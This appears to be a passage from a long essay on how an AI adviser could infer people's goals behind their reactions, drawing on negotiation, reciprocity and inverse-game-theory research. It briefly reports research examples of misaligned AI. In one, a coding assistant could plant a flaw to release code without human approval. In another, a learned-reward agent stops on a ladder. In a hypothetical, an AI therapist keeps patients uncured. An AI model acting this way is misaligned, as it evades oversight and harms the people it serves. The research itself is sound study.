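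*The Mythical Fixed Pie* (Bazerman, 2003) describes a simulation by Thompson in which both sides wanted the same thing on two of the eight issues. Yet 39% of pairs failed to agree on the outcome they both preferred for at least one of those two. Bazerman's workplace example shows how this can happen. An employee wants more training but settles for less because he assumes that management will resist, although management also wants a better-trained workforce. His smaller request is a reaction to a false belief about management, and an assistant that passed on that request would get him less training than both sides wanted.

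The same mistake affects arms control. Bazerman reports a 1990 study in which Lee Ross and Connie Stillinger asked Americans to judge an arms-reduction proposal. When people heard, correctly, that it came from the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, 56% thought it strongly favoured the Soviet Union. When the interviewer implied that it came from President Reagan, 27% thought it favoured the Soviet Union. An AI that learned from the first group's answers alone might conclude that Americans disliked the terms, when many of them were reacting to the source.

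These results, and many like them, support looking behind what people say. *Lose-lose agreements in interdependent decision making* (Thompson and Hrebec, 1996) reviewed 32 experiments on agreements that left both sides worse off than they needed to be. But the researchers who designed Thompson's simulation knew which interests were compatible because they had chosen them, while an adviser in a real dispute has to find out.

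An outsider may be better at inferring each side's goals than the people involved. In *They saw a negotiation*, neutral observers of a negotiation were more likely than the negotiators to notice compatible interests. Greater involvement made partisan observers less accurate and neutral ones more accurate. This partly answers the worry that a representative with twenty years' experience will understand the rival better than an adviser does. However, the observers could watch the negotiation itself, whereas an adviser that hears only from its own side may share that side's mistakes.

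Bazerman recommends a procedure, devised by Howard Raiffa, that gets some of the benefit at little risk. After two sides reach a deal, they ask a third party to look for one they would both prefer. Either side can veto the new deal and keep the old one. An AI adviser could work the same way, treating the person's stated preference as the fallback and offering a new response for them to accept or refuse.

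### Trials of AI agents that bargain for people

In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) tested how much it matters who makes the final decision. They had 243 people play bargaining games in groups of three. Players traded coloured chips that were worth different amounts to each of them, and nobody could see the others' values. Each person played three games, each with a different kind of AI help. An advisor suggested offers, a coach commented on offers the player had drafted, and a delegate bargained on the player's behalf. The same AI model powered all three, and players could choose to act without it in every game.

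Groups earned significantly more only when they had the delegate, yet 44% of players liked the advisor best and 19% the delegate. The AI's offers created more joint gain than people's own offers in every version, but players with an advisor or coach changed or ignored the suggestions and drifted back to the trades people usually make. Players without help earned 21.6% more when delegates were making offers, so the delegates didn't get their results by exploiting others.

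So a new response can beat the one a person would have chosen, and people may discard it if they can. But the experimenters assigned each player's values, so the trial provides little evidence about whether an AI can work out a goal. Some players may also have changed offers for reasons the chip values left out, such as wanting to seem fair. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) likewise gives its agents a fixed payoff to pursue, and compares their bargaining with the equilibrium of a supply-chain game.

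In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), the company's model Claude interviewed 69 employees for less than ten minutes each to find out what they wanted to buy and sell. Claude agents then traded for them without checking back, and made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. People were broadly satisfied, and 46% said they would pay for such a service. One agent bought its user a snowboard identical to one he already owned. It had judged his taste correctly, but he probably didn't need a second one.

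Satisfaction was a poor guide to how well an agent had done. In parallel runs of the market, Anthropic gave some people a weaker model. The stronger model sold the same item for $2.68 more on average and bought it for $2.45 less, but people rated the deals from both models as equally fair. If people can't tell when their agent gets them a worse price, they may not notice when it misreads a subtler goal.

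### When an AI treats a means as an end

Suppose an AI assistant sees Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. If she enjoys vegetables, the assistant should cook them more often. If she dislikes them and eats them only to stay healthy, it should look for a healthier ice cream. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) use this example in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* and prove that an AI that values the means even slightly for their own sake can produce the worst possible result for the person.

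Their model separates reward from value. The reward r(s) of a state s is what the person gets from being in it. The value V*(s) is the sum of that reward and the expected future rewards, each measured against the long-run average, for an agent that acts as well as possible. For example, sitting in a dentist's chair has a low reward but a high value.

The example has three states: a common state with reward 0, an instrumental goal with reward −1, and a terminal goal with a large reward, M. At each step the agent can move or stay. Moving from the common state succeeds only with a small probability, ε. Moving from the instrumental goal always leads to the terminal goal, but the agent can stay at the instrumental goal indefinitely. From the terminal goal it always returns to the common state.

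The person wants the highest average reward per step. An agent that always moves earns an average of ε(M − 1)/(1 + 2ε). If M is 20 and ε is 1/15, it spends 15 of every 17 steps in the common state, one at the instrumental goal and one at the terminal goal. It earns 19 over those 17 steps, or about 1.12 per step. An agent that stops at the instrumental goal earns −1 at every step, the lowest average any behaviour can produce.

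The AI doesn't know r and works from a learned reward, r̂. Marklund and colleagues say that r̂ conflates reward and value if

c·r̂ + k = (1 − β)r + βV*

for some positive number c, some number k, and some β above 0 and no greater than 1. The numbers c and k only stretch and shift the scale, which doesn't affect which behaviour scores best. The degree of conflation is β. At β = 1, the AI treats value as if it were reward.

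When M is 20, ε is 1/15, and the common state's value is set to 0, the instrumental goal has a value of about 16.8 and the terminal goal about 18.9. These values are close because the instrumental goal is only one step from the terminal one. Mixing a little value into the instrumental goal's score is therefore enough to turn it from negative to positive.

| Degree of conflation (β) | Learned reward per step for stopping at the instrumental goal | Learned reward per step for always moving | True reward per step from whichever scores higher |
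|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.00 | 1.12 | 1.12 |
| 0.1 | 0.78 | 1.22 | 1.12 |
| 0.2 | 2.55 | 1.31 | −1.00 |
| 1 | 16.76 | 2.10 | −1.00 |

At a β of about 0.13, the agent switches directly from the best possible behaviour to the worst. Marklund and colleagues prove that the same happens at any fixed degree of conflation, however slight, once M is large enough and ε small enough. A large M makes the instrumental goal more valuable and so raises its learned score. When ε is small, every visit to the terminal goal involves a long wait, while the agent can collect the learned reward at the instrumental goal on every step.

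Standard reward learning can completely conflate reward with value. People compare short clips of behaviour, and the usual method assumes that they score each clip by adding up the rewards in it, then choose with some noise. Marklund and colleagues assume that people also account for where a clip leads by adding the value of its last state. Take two one-step clips that start in the same state, one ending in s and the other in s′. The shared start cancels out, so the person's choice depends on V*(s) − V*(s′). The usual method attributes the same choice to r̂(s) − r̂(s′).

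With unlimited comparisons that link all the states, the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant, so β is 1. In the three-state example, the agent then earns −1 whenever M exceeds (1 + ε + ε²)/(1 − ε²), which is only about 1.08 when ε is 1/15. Longer clips include more of the actual reward, so the learned reward becomes a mixture of reward and value, but Marklund and colleagues say severe misalignment still follows.

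Something similar has happened in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player has to use a ladder to get a key and complete the level. Marklund and colleagues describe a 2018 experiment in which an agent with a learned reward climbed to the top rung and stayed there. They also imagine an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder. Human therapists ask patients to resist a compulsion for a minute, then for longer and longer. An AI that had learned to value the one-minute successes might keep producing them and never cure anyone, because patients would stop coming once they were cured.

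The therapist is hypothetical, and the theorem about slight conflation covers only the three-state example. Marklund and colleagues expect similar trouble wherever very good states are hard to revisit and an unrewarding step towards them is easy to repeat, but they leave a general proof to later work. They also say their definition of conflation is probably too strict to fit real cases exactly. Some ways of rewarding progress are harmless. They cite Knox and colleagues, who found that an AI still behaves optimally if its learned reward measures exactly how much worse each action is than the best one available. But agents did poorly in a set of tests when the learned reward only approximated this measure.

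One remedy is to change the assumption about how people choose. Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, describes a method that scores each clip by its rewards plus the value of its final state, and learns both from people's choices.

### Extending the result to reactions

Marklund and colleagues' model has one agent, in an environment whose probabilities never change, so applying it to people's reactions to other agents extends their work.

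A learner can also easily confuse value with reward when there is a rival. Arming is valuable to a security-seeking country only while its rival is likely to arm. A learner that mistakes this value for a reward therefore includes the rival's past behaviour in its estimate of the country's preferences. In the one-agent model, a state's value changes only if the environment does, but with a rival it can also change as soon as the rival's behaviour does.

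The worst-case result doesn't carry over as easily. A security seeker that arms against a disarmed rival gets 2, which is less than the 3 it could have had but well above its worst outcome of 0. To reproduce the trap, the means must be easy to repeat and chances to achieve the end must be rare. Suppose a government builds up its forces to bring a rival to the negotiating table. The build-up costs 1 a year, a treaty would be worth a great deal, and chances to sign one are rare. An adviser that had learned to value the build-up for its own sake might keep building and let those chances pass. But a real rival would respond to an endless build-up, perhaps with one of its own, and the three-state model doesn't represent that response.

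Inferring goals is risky because a wrongly inferred goal also carries over to new situations. *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment* (Dragan, 2024) describes a coding assistant that developers reward when its code goes into use. The assistant may learn the goal of getting code into use, which is slightly different from writing code that people want. The difference matters little while people check every change, but if they give the assistant more freedom, its best plan might be to plant a flaw that lets it release code without their approval. An AI that only copied its developers' habits would be less likely to come up with this plan.

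### Choosing when the goal is uncertain

An adviser that is unsure of the country's goal can give each possible goal a probability and choose whatever does best on average. Suppose it thinks the country is equally likely to be a security seeker, an advantage seeker or a lover of arms. Past requests for weapons against an armed rival don't change these odds, because all three would have made such requests equally often.

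| Choice | Security seeker | Advantage seeker | Lover of arms | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm against a disarmed rival | 2 | 4 | 1 | 7/3 |
| Disarm against a disarmed rival | 3 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Stay armed against an armed rival | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sign a treaty under which both disarm | 3 | 3 | 0 | 2 |

If the rival has just disarmed, the adviser should keep arming, since 7/3 is more than 2. Disarming is still better only if the security seeker is more than 50% likely. An adviser that reasons about goals may therefore act exactly like one that copies reactions.

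Compared with a continued stand-off, signing the treaty gains 2 each for the security seeker and the advantage seeker and loses 1 for the lover of arms, an average gain of 1. Signing remains the better choice unless the chance that the adviser is advising the lover of arms is more than two-thirds. The adviser can therefore recommend signing without knowing which of the three it is advising.

The adviser would also gain from knowing the country's type. If it knew the type before choosing whether to arm against the disarmed rival, it would disarm for the security seeker and arm for the others. The payoffs would be 3, 4 and 1, an average of 8/3, which is 1/3 more than without knowing the type. The gain is the same before the treaty decision, where the adviser would sign for everyone except the lover of arms. The adviser needs to know whether the country is a security seeker when choosing whether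 to arm, and whether it is a lover of arms when deciding on the treaty.

Noisy evidence is less valuable. Suppose the adviser once saw the country disarm against a disarmed rival, and that people make mistakes at the earlier rate, with β = 1 in the quantal response formula. A security seeker disarms in that situation about 73% of the time, and each of the other two types does so about 27% of the time. Seeing the country disarm therefore raises the probability that it is a security seeker from one third to 0.73/(0.73 + 0.27 + 0.27), or about 58%, which is just enough to make disarming the better choice. Calculated before seeing the choice, the observation raises the adviser's expected payoff by only about 0.06.

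All these sums assume that 1 unit of utility means the same for each type, but a perfect best responder's choices don't show that it does. If we triple the security seeker's utilities, its best responses stay the same. But disarming against a disarmed rival is now worth 4 on average and arming is worth 11/3, so the adviser should disarm. An adviser that averages over possible goals has to decide how to compare utilities across them, and its advice can depend on that decision.

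### Asking the person

The adviser could also ask what the person wants. Van Roy illustrates this with the story of King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and lost his food and his daughter. A genie that was unsure what the king wanted could have asked whether he meant food too.

Researchers study this kind of problem as an assistance game. On a podcast about AI risk, the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell described it to Daniel Filan as a game in which a person and an AI share one goal. The AI has to maximise the person's utility, but only the person knows what that is, so the AI has to learn it from their interactions. The simplest version is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which the person and a robot take turns acting and only the person can see the rewards.

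Hadfield-Menell describes a robot that watches someone's morning routine and adopts the same rewards for itself. It would wash its own face and try to drink coffee. In an assistance game, the robot should instead make the coffee while the person washes. The person may also deliberately behave differently because they know the robot is learning from what they do.

In the arms example, asking is worthwhile if the representative can answer accurately and the loss from asking is less than the answer's value of 1/3. A question about the treaty would take a minute of the representative's time. The loss could be much larger if the rival might rearm while the adviser waited for a reply.

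Hadfield-Menell regards assistance games mainly as a tool for analysis, and thinks that designing a present-day system as the solution to one would not meaningfully reduce the risk from very advanced AI, because current methods can't track the right kinds of uncertainty about what people want. People also have limited ability to explain their goals, and real situations involve several people whose wants change over time.

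The simplest assistance game does not include a rival who might listen in. An agent that knows its user's goal can reveal it, and *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) measures the harm by having the other side adjust its concessions to what the agent reveals. In the arms example, a leak might help, because a rival security seeker would be more willing to disarm if it learned it was facing another security seeker, and an advantage seeker would arm anyway. But a buyer whose agent reveals the most they would pay for a bicycle will probably end up paying that much.

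## The case that some reactions are goals in themselves

An adviser that works out a new response assumes that the old one was only a means to an end. That is true of a security seeker, who loses nothing when the weapons are removed. But suppose a woman plans to help a neighbour pack for a move abroad, because the neighbour once helped her pack. An assistant that thought she was helping in order to earn future favours would cancel the plan, since the neighbour won't be able to repay her. If she simply wants to return the kindness, cancelling the plan takes away what she wanted.

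*Interdependent Preferences and Reciprocity* (Sobel, 2005) distinguishes intrinsic from instrumental reciprocity. For people motivated by intrinsic reciprocity, helping those who have treated them kindly and hurting those who have treated them badly are goals in themselves, and they will give up something of their own to do so. In instrumental reciprocity, a selfish person does the same things to serve another goal, such as keeping a profitable relationship going or building a reputation for reliability.

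Sobel's main example is Paul, an executive who loses his job after more than ten years when business turns bad. On his last day he destroys vital documents, and he keeps sabotaging the company's computer files until someone catches him six months later. Nobody pays him for this, and he risks criminal penalties. He may want future employers to know that nobody can push him around. That only works if people know he did it, and he has less reason to do it the older he is, because he has fewer working years left to benefit. Or he may want to return an insult. Then his age shouldn't matter and he gains nothing from publicity, but he should be less angry if his boss, Marsha, had no choice but to fire him or had rewarded his service before he left.

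Marsha needs to know whether Paul is guarding a reputation or retaliating for an insult. In the first case, she can change what he stands to gain after he leaves, but in the second, she has to treat him better while he still works there.

An assistant that correctly identified Paul's goal wouldn't have to help him. Harsanyi's exclusion of resentment and malice would rule out Paul's wish to commit sabotage, but not the woman's wish to help her neighbour. Both wishes can also be useful to the people who have them. Battigalli (2025), in *Reciprocity*, notes that guilt can make people keep promises that cost them money, and that anger can make them carry out threats even when doing so leaves them worse off. Others may therefore trust or fear them, but a person can want to keep a promise without having thought about these effects.

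### Who chooses, and what the options mean

People also want to follow shared norms. In *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997), the economist Amartya Sen describes a guest at a garden party who spots the most comfortable chair. The guest would be delighted if the host insisted they sit in it, but won't rush to take it. Although the guest would end up in the same chair either way, they care about who chooses it.

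Suppose a guest values comfort at 2, the embarrassment of grabbing the best chair at −3, and a plain chair at 0. The guest gets 2 if the host assigns them the best chair but −1 if they take it themselves, so they sit on a plain one. A household robot that learned from this choice would keep bringing plain chairs. A robot that inferred the guest's taste for comfort might rush to reserve the best chair, which would be worse if everyone thought it was acting for the guest. To do better, the robot has to learn both the guest's taste and the norm against grabbing the best chair, and whether that norm applies to what it does for the guest.

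Some choices depend on the available options only because the options provide information. In *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), Sen imagines someone who would accept an acquaintance's invitation to tea, but goes home when the acquaintance offers a choice of tea or cocaine. The visitor has learned something about the host from the longer menu. The visitor's goal hasn't changed, and an adviser who knew the host well could say whether it was safe to stay. Such information wouldn't make the guest at the garden party happy to grab the chair.

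Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give norms a larger role. They argue that an AI system should follow standards suited to its social role, such as assistant, and that the people affected should negotiate and agree on these standards. On this view, a norm is more than an entry in one person's utility function. The robot should leave the best chair alone even if its owner would happily grab it, and an assistant should refuse to help Paul because employers would never agree to a standard that allowed sabotage. This approach deals with spite better than serving whatever a person wants, but it helps less in an arms race, where the two governments may not agree on what counts as a provocation.

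### Refusing an unfair offer

Economists use the ultimatum game to study the wish to punish unfairness. A proposer suggests how to split a sum of money, and a responder accepts or refuses. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. A responder who cared only about money would accept any positive offer.

In 1999 Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed a utility function for people who dislike inequality. Dreber, Fudenberg and Rand (2014), in *Who Cooperates in Repeated Games*, describe it and test it. If the person gets x and the other player gets y, the person's utility is

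U = x − α·max(y − x, 0) − λ·max(x − y, 0).

Here α is the weight on being behind and λ is the weight on being ahead. Suppose the proposer offers to keep 8 and give the responder 2. Accepting is worth 2 − 6α, because the responder is 6 behind. Refusing is worth 0, because both get nothing. The responder therefore refuses if α is greater than 1/3.

An adviser that looked only at money would accept the offer of 2. Accepting is worth −4 to a responder with α = 1, so the adviser would leave the responder worse off than refusing would. Fehr and Schmidt favour α = 2 and λ = 0.6 for people who care about fairness. A responder with α = 2 refuses any offer below 4 out of 10.

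This formula treats fairness as a preference about who ends up with what. Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2003), in *On the Nature of Fair Behavior*, tested whether such a preference is enough to explain how people react to offers. Each proposer could offer 8/2 or one alternative, which the experimenters varied. In one version the alternative was also 8/2, so the proposer had no real choice.

| Alternative open to the proposer (proposer/responder) | Responders who refused 8/2 |
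|---|---|
| 5/5 | 44% |
| 2/8 | 27% |
| None | 18% |
| 10/0 | 9% |

A utility function over payoffs can't produce this pattern. In every version, a responder who gets the 8/2 offer chooses between 8/2 and 0/0. The function gives each outcome the same utility whatever else the proposer could have done, so the responder should make the same choice every time. If α varies from person to person, some people refuse and others accept, but the proportion who refuse should still be the same in all four versions. Random mistakes can't explain the pattern either, because in the quantal response formula the chance of refusing depends only on the gap between the two utilities, which is the same in every version.

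The responders were reacting to what the offer showed about the proposer. Someone who chooses 8/2 over an equal split looks greedy, while someone who chooses it over 10/0 looks fairly generous. A utility function that represents this has to include what the other person did and could have done. *A characterization of intrinsic reciprocity* (Segal and Sobel, 2008) studies players who have preferences over strategies and rank an opponent's strategies by how nice they are. A simple version is U = x + w·y, where the weight w on the other person's payoff rises when that person is kind and falls when they are unkind. Accepting 8/2 is then worth 2 + 8w, so the responder refuses when w is below −1/4. A responder might have a w of −0.3 towards a proposer who passed up an equal split and −0.1 towards one who had no choice, and would refuse only the first one's offer.

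Still, 18% refused when the proposer had no choice, which suggests that some people dislike unequal results whatever caused them. Falk and Fischbacher's model in *A theory of reciprocity* (2005) combines both motives. Charness and Rabin found that their subjects cared more about raising everyone's payoffs, especially the lowest, than about reducing differences. Someone who cared only about raising payoffs would never refuse an 8/2 offer, because refusing leaves both players with nothing. But Charness and Rabin also found that people stop making sacrifices for others who won't make any, and sometimes punish unfair behaviour.

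### How much cooperation is strategic?

If many people want to return kindness for its own sake, an adviser should be slow to dismiss cooperation as mere strategy. Reuben and Suetens (2011), in *Revisiting strategic versus non-strategic cooperation*, designed an experiment to separate strategic cooperation from returning kindness for its own sake. Pairs of people played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, with a 60% chance of another round after each one. Each player got 22 points if both cooperated and 15 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 33 and the other got 10.

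One player moved first. The other said in advance how they would respond to cooperation and to defection, both if the round was the last and if it wasn't, so they didn't have to guess what the first player would do. A player who returns cooperation only when the game will continue is building a reputation, but one who also returns it in the last round must have some other reason.

Of the second movers' strategies, 44% were to always defect, 33% were to build a reputation, only 6% were to match the first mover's choice in every round, and 5% were to always cooperate. About 13% followed other patterns. Reputation building accounted for 57% of the second movers' cooperative choices, unconditional cooperation for 17%, and consistent reciprocity for 14%.

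An observer who saw only the rounds before the last would have trouble telling these people apart. Among the strategies that matched the first mover's choice while the game continued, about five in six switched to defecting in the last round. An AI that learned from the earlier rounds and treated matching as a goal would keep cooperating in the last round, and a reputation builder would lose 11 points as a result.

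Even the reputation builders depended on other people having intrinsic motives. Reuben and Suetens set the points and the chance of another round so that cooperation wouldn't be worthwhile if everyone cared only about their own points and knew that everyone else did too. Under simplifying assumptions, building a reputation is worthwhile only if more than 2.8% of first movers reciprocate for its own sake, so a few people with intrinsic motives can cause a lot of strategic cooperation. The exact shares are uncertain because only 30 of the 180 participants were second movers in the main version, and the 6% represents a handful of choices.

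A larger share of people returned kindness in an experiment that gave them no strategic reason to do so. Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, put 140 students into groups of four and gave each student 20 tokens. Each token was worth 1 to a student who kept it, or paid 0.4 to everyone in the group if put into a common project. In a game they knew they would play only once, students filled in a table with how much they would contribute for each possible average contribution by the others. A random draw could make a student's table count for real money.

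Fischbacher and Gächter classified 55% of the students as conditional cooperators, who gave more when others gave more, and 23% as free riders, who gave nothing regardless of what others gave. Another 12% gave more up to a point and then less, and 10% fitted no pattern. Because the game was played once, none of the students could have given in the tables in order to gain in later rounds.

Being kind cost more in one experiment than in the other, which may explain part of the difference between their results. In Reuben and Suetens's last round, 21% of second movers returned cooperation. Doing so cost them 11 points and gave the first mover 12, so it makes sense for someone with utility x + w·y only if w is above 11/12. Contributing a token cost a student 0.6 and gave the other three 1.2 between them, so w only has to be above 1/2. Students could also give only a few of their tokens. Neither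 percentage therefore measures how common the motive is in general.

The same students also played ten rounds in groups that changed each time, half of them before filling in the table and half afterwards. Contributions fell over the rounds, which Fischbacher and Gächter attributed to conditional cooperators who match others only partly. In the average table, a student gave about 0.96 tokens plus 0.43 for each token in the others' average contribution. If everyone followed that rule and expected the others to repeat their last contribution, an average of 8 tokens would fall to 4.4 in the next round and 2.8 in the one after. The real decline was slower because people changed their expectations gradually. By the end, people who wanted to cooperate with cooperators were acting much like free riders, so an AI that saw only the last rounds would conclude that nobody cared about the others.

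Some of the apparent kindness may be confusion. In *Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments*, Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West (2016) had people play a similar game with computers, which gain nothing from anyone's contribution. People divided into the same types as before, and about half still looked like conditional cooperators. Fischbacher and Gächter had made every student answer ten questions about the rules correctly before starting, but people who can calculate a payoff may still think they earn more by matching others. In *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games*, Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022) also dispute that disappointed altruists cause the decline.

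Dreber and colleagues instead compared how 278 people played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with how generous they were elsewhere. Cooperating cost a player 2 units and gave the partner 3, 4, 5 or 8, depending on the session. Each round had a 7/8 chance of being followed by another, and the computer reversed one choice in eight at random. When the benefit was 3, the only Nash equilibrium was for everyone to always defect. The higher benefits also allowed equilibria with cooperation. Later, most of the players divided $6 between themselves and a stranger who had no say, and 45% gave something.

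The people who gave money away cooperated about 16 percentage points more than the others when cooperation wasn't an equilibrium. When it was, they cooperated only about 4 points more, which could easily be chance. In those sessions, players who gave nothing were if anything less likely to defect all the time, and between 75% and 83% of players rated earning the most points above helping their partner as a reason to cooperate. Dreber and colleagues give no percentage for strategic cooperation, but conclude that long-term earnings are the main motive when cooperation can be an equilibrium. *Intrinsic and Instrumental Reciprocity* (Cabral, Ozbay and Schotter, 2014) reaches a similar conclusion about people who accept losses in a repeated game, though it also reports a subtler effect of past kindness.

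An adviser has more reason to suspect that cooperation is strategic in a long relationship that benefits both sides. When someone cooperates even though it won't leave them better off, an intrinsic motive is a better guess.

### If any reaction can be a goal

Game theory can represent people whose preferences depend on what others do. Morris and Takahashi (2012), in *Games in Preference Form and Preference Rationalizability*, give the example of Ann and Bob choosing between an old restaurant and a new one. If both say yes to the new one, they go there, and if both say no, they go to the old one. If they disagree, they go to the new one with probability 2/3. On average, the new restaurant is worth 15 to Ann and the old one 12. Saying yes always makes the new one more likely, so it seems obvious that she should say yes.

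But suppose that the new restaurant is worth 30 to Ann if Bob says yes and 0 if he says no. She thinks each answer is equally likely, so the new restaurant is still worth 15 to her on average. If she says yes, she gets 30 when Bob says yes and 1/3 × 12 = 4 when he says no, for an average of 17. If she says no, she gets 2/3 × 30 + 1/3 × 12 = 24 when Bob says yes and 12 when he says no, for an average of 18. So she should say no. Saying yes raises the chance of going to the new restaurant more when Bob says no than when he says yes, and she doesn't want to go there when he says no.

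An adviser that knew only that Ann preferred the new restaurant on average would give her the wrong answer. It would also need to know why Bob's answer matters to her, and the same numbers can represent two different reasons. She may enjoy a meal more when Bob is keen on it, which is part of her goal. Or she may think Bob has heard something about the food, in which case a good review could replace his opinion.

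If reactions can count as goals, some goal will fit any pattern of play. For any rule for responding to others, we can write a utility function that gives 1 for following the rule and 0 for breaking it, so that following the rule is always a best response. Fitting the data is therefore no evidence that the person has such a goal.

A fourth person in the arms example could be a matcher, who gets 1 for doing whatever the rival does and 0 otherwise. The matcher arms against an armed rival and disarms against a disarmed one, just like the security seeker. They even make mistakes equally often, because for both of them the better action is worth 1 more than the worse one, whatever the rival does. But a treaty under which both sides disarm is worth 2 more than the stand-off to the security seeker and nothing extra to the matcher.

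Morris and Takahashi limit how far preferences can vary. In the restaurant example, the new place can be worth anything from 0 to 120 to Ann. Without such limits, their method for working out which actions rational players might choose fails in several ways. For example, a slight change in the rules of the game can change its predictions abruptly.

Sobel writes of explanations for Paul's sabotage that "rejecting a model is easy, rejecting an approach is nearly impossible", because somebody who believes in intrinsic reciprocity can always find a version that fits. Dreber and colleagues likewise complain that theories based on intentions are usually too flexible to predict much in games with many rounds. They could test Fehr and Schmidt's formula because they fixed α at 2 and λ at 0.6 beforehand, and it predicted behavior badly. When cooperation could be an equilibrium, the strategy with the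 highest utility under the formula was to defect first and then copy the partner, but no more than 5% of people used it.

A goal that someone really holds should also show up in a different game. Fischbacher and Gächter used each student's table to predict that student's contributions in the ten rounds. The predictions were informative but far from perfect. Among students who fitted a pattern, each extra token predicted went with about 0.4 extra tokens contributed in the first five rounds and 0.6 in the last five, after allowing for what the student expected others to give. Students gave more than their tables predicted, especially early on, and Fischbacher and Gächter suggest that some may have been trying to encourage the others. Whether students filled in the table before or after the ten rounds made no difference to their answers, which suggests that playing the game hadn't created the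 preferences.

### Telling a goal from a strategy

The experiments suggest several changes an adviser could look for, or ask about.

| Change in the situation | Someone who reciprocates because it pays | Someone who wants to reciprocate |
|---|---|---|
| Both people know they will never meet again | Stops | Continues |
| Nobody will find out who acted | Stops, if the aim was a reputation | Continues |
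| The other person had no choice | Responds as before, if the future gains are the same | Responds less strongly |
| The other player is a computer that gains nothing | Continues, if it pays | Stops |

In *Facing the Grim Truth* (Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko, 2021), people played a repeated prisoner's dilemma against a robot that would cooperate until they defected and then defect for ever. The chance of another round varied, so that cooperating sometimes earned more than defecting and sometimes didn't. Players knew the robot's rule, so uncertainty about the robot couldn't explain their choices. If they cooperated when defecting would have earned more, it had to come from a mistake or a bias towards cooperation.

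How a person acts in a known last round can be misleading evidence about their goals. In *Instrumental Reciprocity as an Error* (2018), Reuben and Suetens designed games in which returning cooperation only while the game continues is a mistake for anyone who wants money, whatever they believe about the other player. Many people did it anyway. A person who stops cooperating at the end may therefore have been following a rule of thumb, or may feel that they owe something only to people they still deal with.

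Social pressure can also look like an intrinsic motive. *Rethinking Reciprocity* (Malmendier and colleagues) objects that most theories assume people return kindness because they want to reward it, when some do so because refusing would be awkward. Letting people avoid the situation is how to tell the two motives apart. Someone who crosses the street to avoid a charity collector, but gives when cornered, would probably be glad of an assistant that found a quieter route. By contrast, the woman with the neighbour would not want an assistant to give her an excuse to miss Saturday.

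Some of these tests occur in everyday life. A traveller who eats alone in a town they will never visit again and leaves a good tip isn't doing it to get better service next time or to impress a companion. The tip could still be a habit from restaurants where tipping does improve later service, so an assistant that handles the bill could ask whether the traveller would mind skipping it.

The same kind of question applies to the country that says it will retaliate if attacked, even though yielding would then be worth 2 and retaliating only 1. The adviser could ask the representative whether the country would still want to retaliate if no other government would ever find out and the attacker could never attack again. If so, the payoffs omit the value the country places on retaliation for its own sake. If that value adds more than 1 to the payoff for retaliating, then retaliating is the best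 response even after the attack, and the adviser can carry out the threat without binding itself in advance.

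## Can a goal be recovered from play? Inverse game theory

An adviser can serve the goal behind a reaction only if it can learn what that goal is. Sometimes it can ask, but often it has only a record of what people did, and some of those people may be rivals who would never answer its questions. In inverse game theory, researchers use such a record to infer the players' utilities, whereas in ordinary game theory they use known utilities to predict how people will play.

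### Turning play into inequalities

Inverse game theory usually starts by assuming that no player could have gained by acting differently on their own. Kuleshov and Schrijvers (*Inverse Game Theory*, 2016) write this assumption as a list of inequalities. They use correlated equilibrium, in which players may receive suggested actions from a shared signal, such as a traffic light, and nobody gains by ignoring the suggestion. A Nash equilibrium is the special case in which the players choose independently.

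Let p(a, s) be how often a person takes action a while the others do s, and let u(a, s) be what that outcome is worth to the person. Then for every action a and every alternative b,

Σₛ p(a, s) × [u(a, s) − u(b, s)] ≥ 0.

This means that when the person chose a, switching to b would not have raised their utility on average. Every p is known from the record, so the only unknowns in each inequality are the utilities, each multiplied by a known number. Linear programming, a standard method for such problems, can find utilities that satisfy all the inequalities or show that none exist.

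Suppose two neighbouring countries both arm in half of all years and both disarm in the other half, depending on a signal they can both see. Arming is sensible for the first country only if, when its rival arms, it does at least as well by arming as by disarming. Disarming is sensible only if, when its rival disarms, it does at least as well by disarming as by arming. The security seeker meets both conditions. The advantage seeker and the lover of arms fail the second, because each would rather have weapons when the rival has none. Of the three, only the security seeker would fit this record.

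The number of outcomes grows quickly with the number of players. If 20 countries each choose whether to arm, there are more than a million outcomes, and each country's utility function must assign a number to every one. But if a country cares only about its own weapons and those of three neighbours, 16 numbers are enough. Kuleshov and Schrijvers show that in most games with such compact descriptions, the work of finding suitable utilities grows only moderately with the size of the game. In a traffic game, for example, a driver cares how many other people are using each road. For the inequalities, we then need only the chance that a given number of others will use a road, which we can calculate by adding the drivers one at a time. We can also pool records from days when different roads were closed, as long as the drivers' utilities stay the same.

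Finding utilities that fit a given Nash equilibrium can be easier than finding an equilibrium from given utilities. It takes only a linear program, whereas nobody knows a fast way to find an equilibrium in every game, even with only two players.

The problem becomes much harder if the observer doesn't know who affects whom. Kuleshov and Schrijvers prove that finding the utilities and the network of influences together is NP-hard, so a fast method for every case would also give fast methods for a large class of problems for which none is known. Their proof turns a well-known logic puzzle into a set of games. The puzzle is a list of clauses, each containing three statements or their negations, and the solver must decide which statements are true so that every clause has at least one item that holds. Each clause becomes a game, and each statement becomes a player who chooses "true" or "false".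 In every game, an extra player influences one of the clause's three players, but the observer can't see which. To find utilities that fit, the observer has to choose these links so that no linked player seems to want "true" in one game and "false" in another, and any choice that works also solves the puzzle.

An arms adviser could have a similar difficulty, because a country may be reacting to any of several neighbours. But if the country reacts to the same neighbour throughout the record, the adviser can test each one in turn.

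*Efficient Inverse Multiagent Learning* (Goktas, Greenwald and colleagues, 2025) extends the fast methods to many games with continuous choices and some that last many rounds. It sets up a contest in which one side chooses utilities that make the observed play look sensible and the other looks for deviations that would have given a player more utility. In a test on Spanish electricity markets, this approach predicted prices better than ARIMA, a widely used forecasting method. But a model can forecast well with the wrong utilities, which matters when an adviser wants to change how people play.

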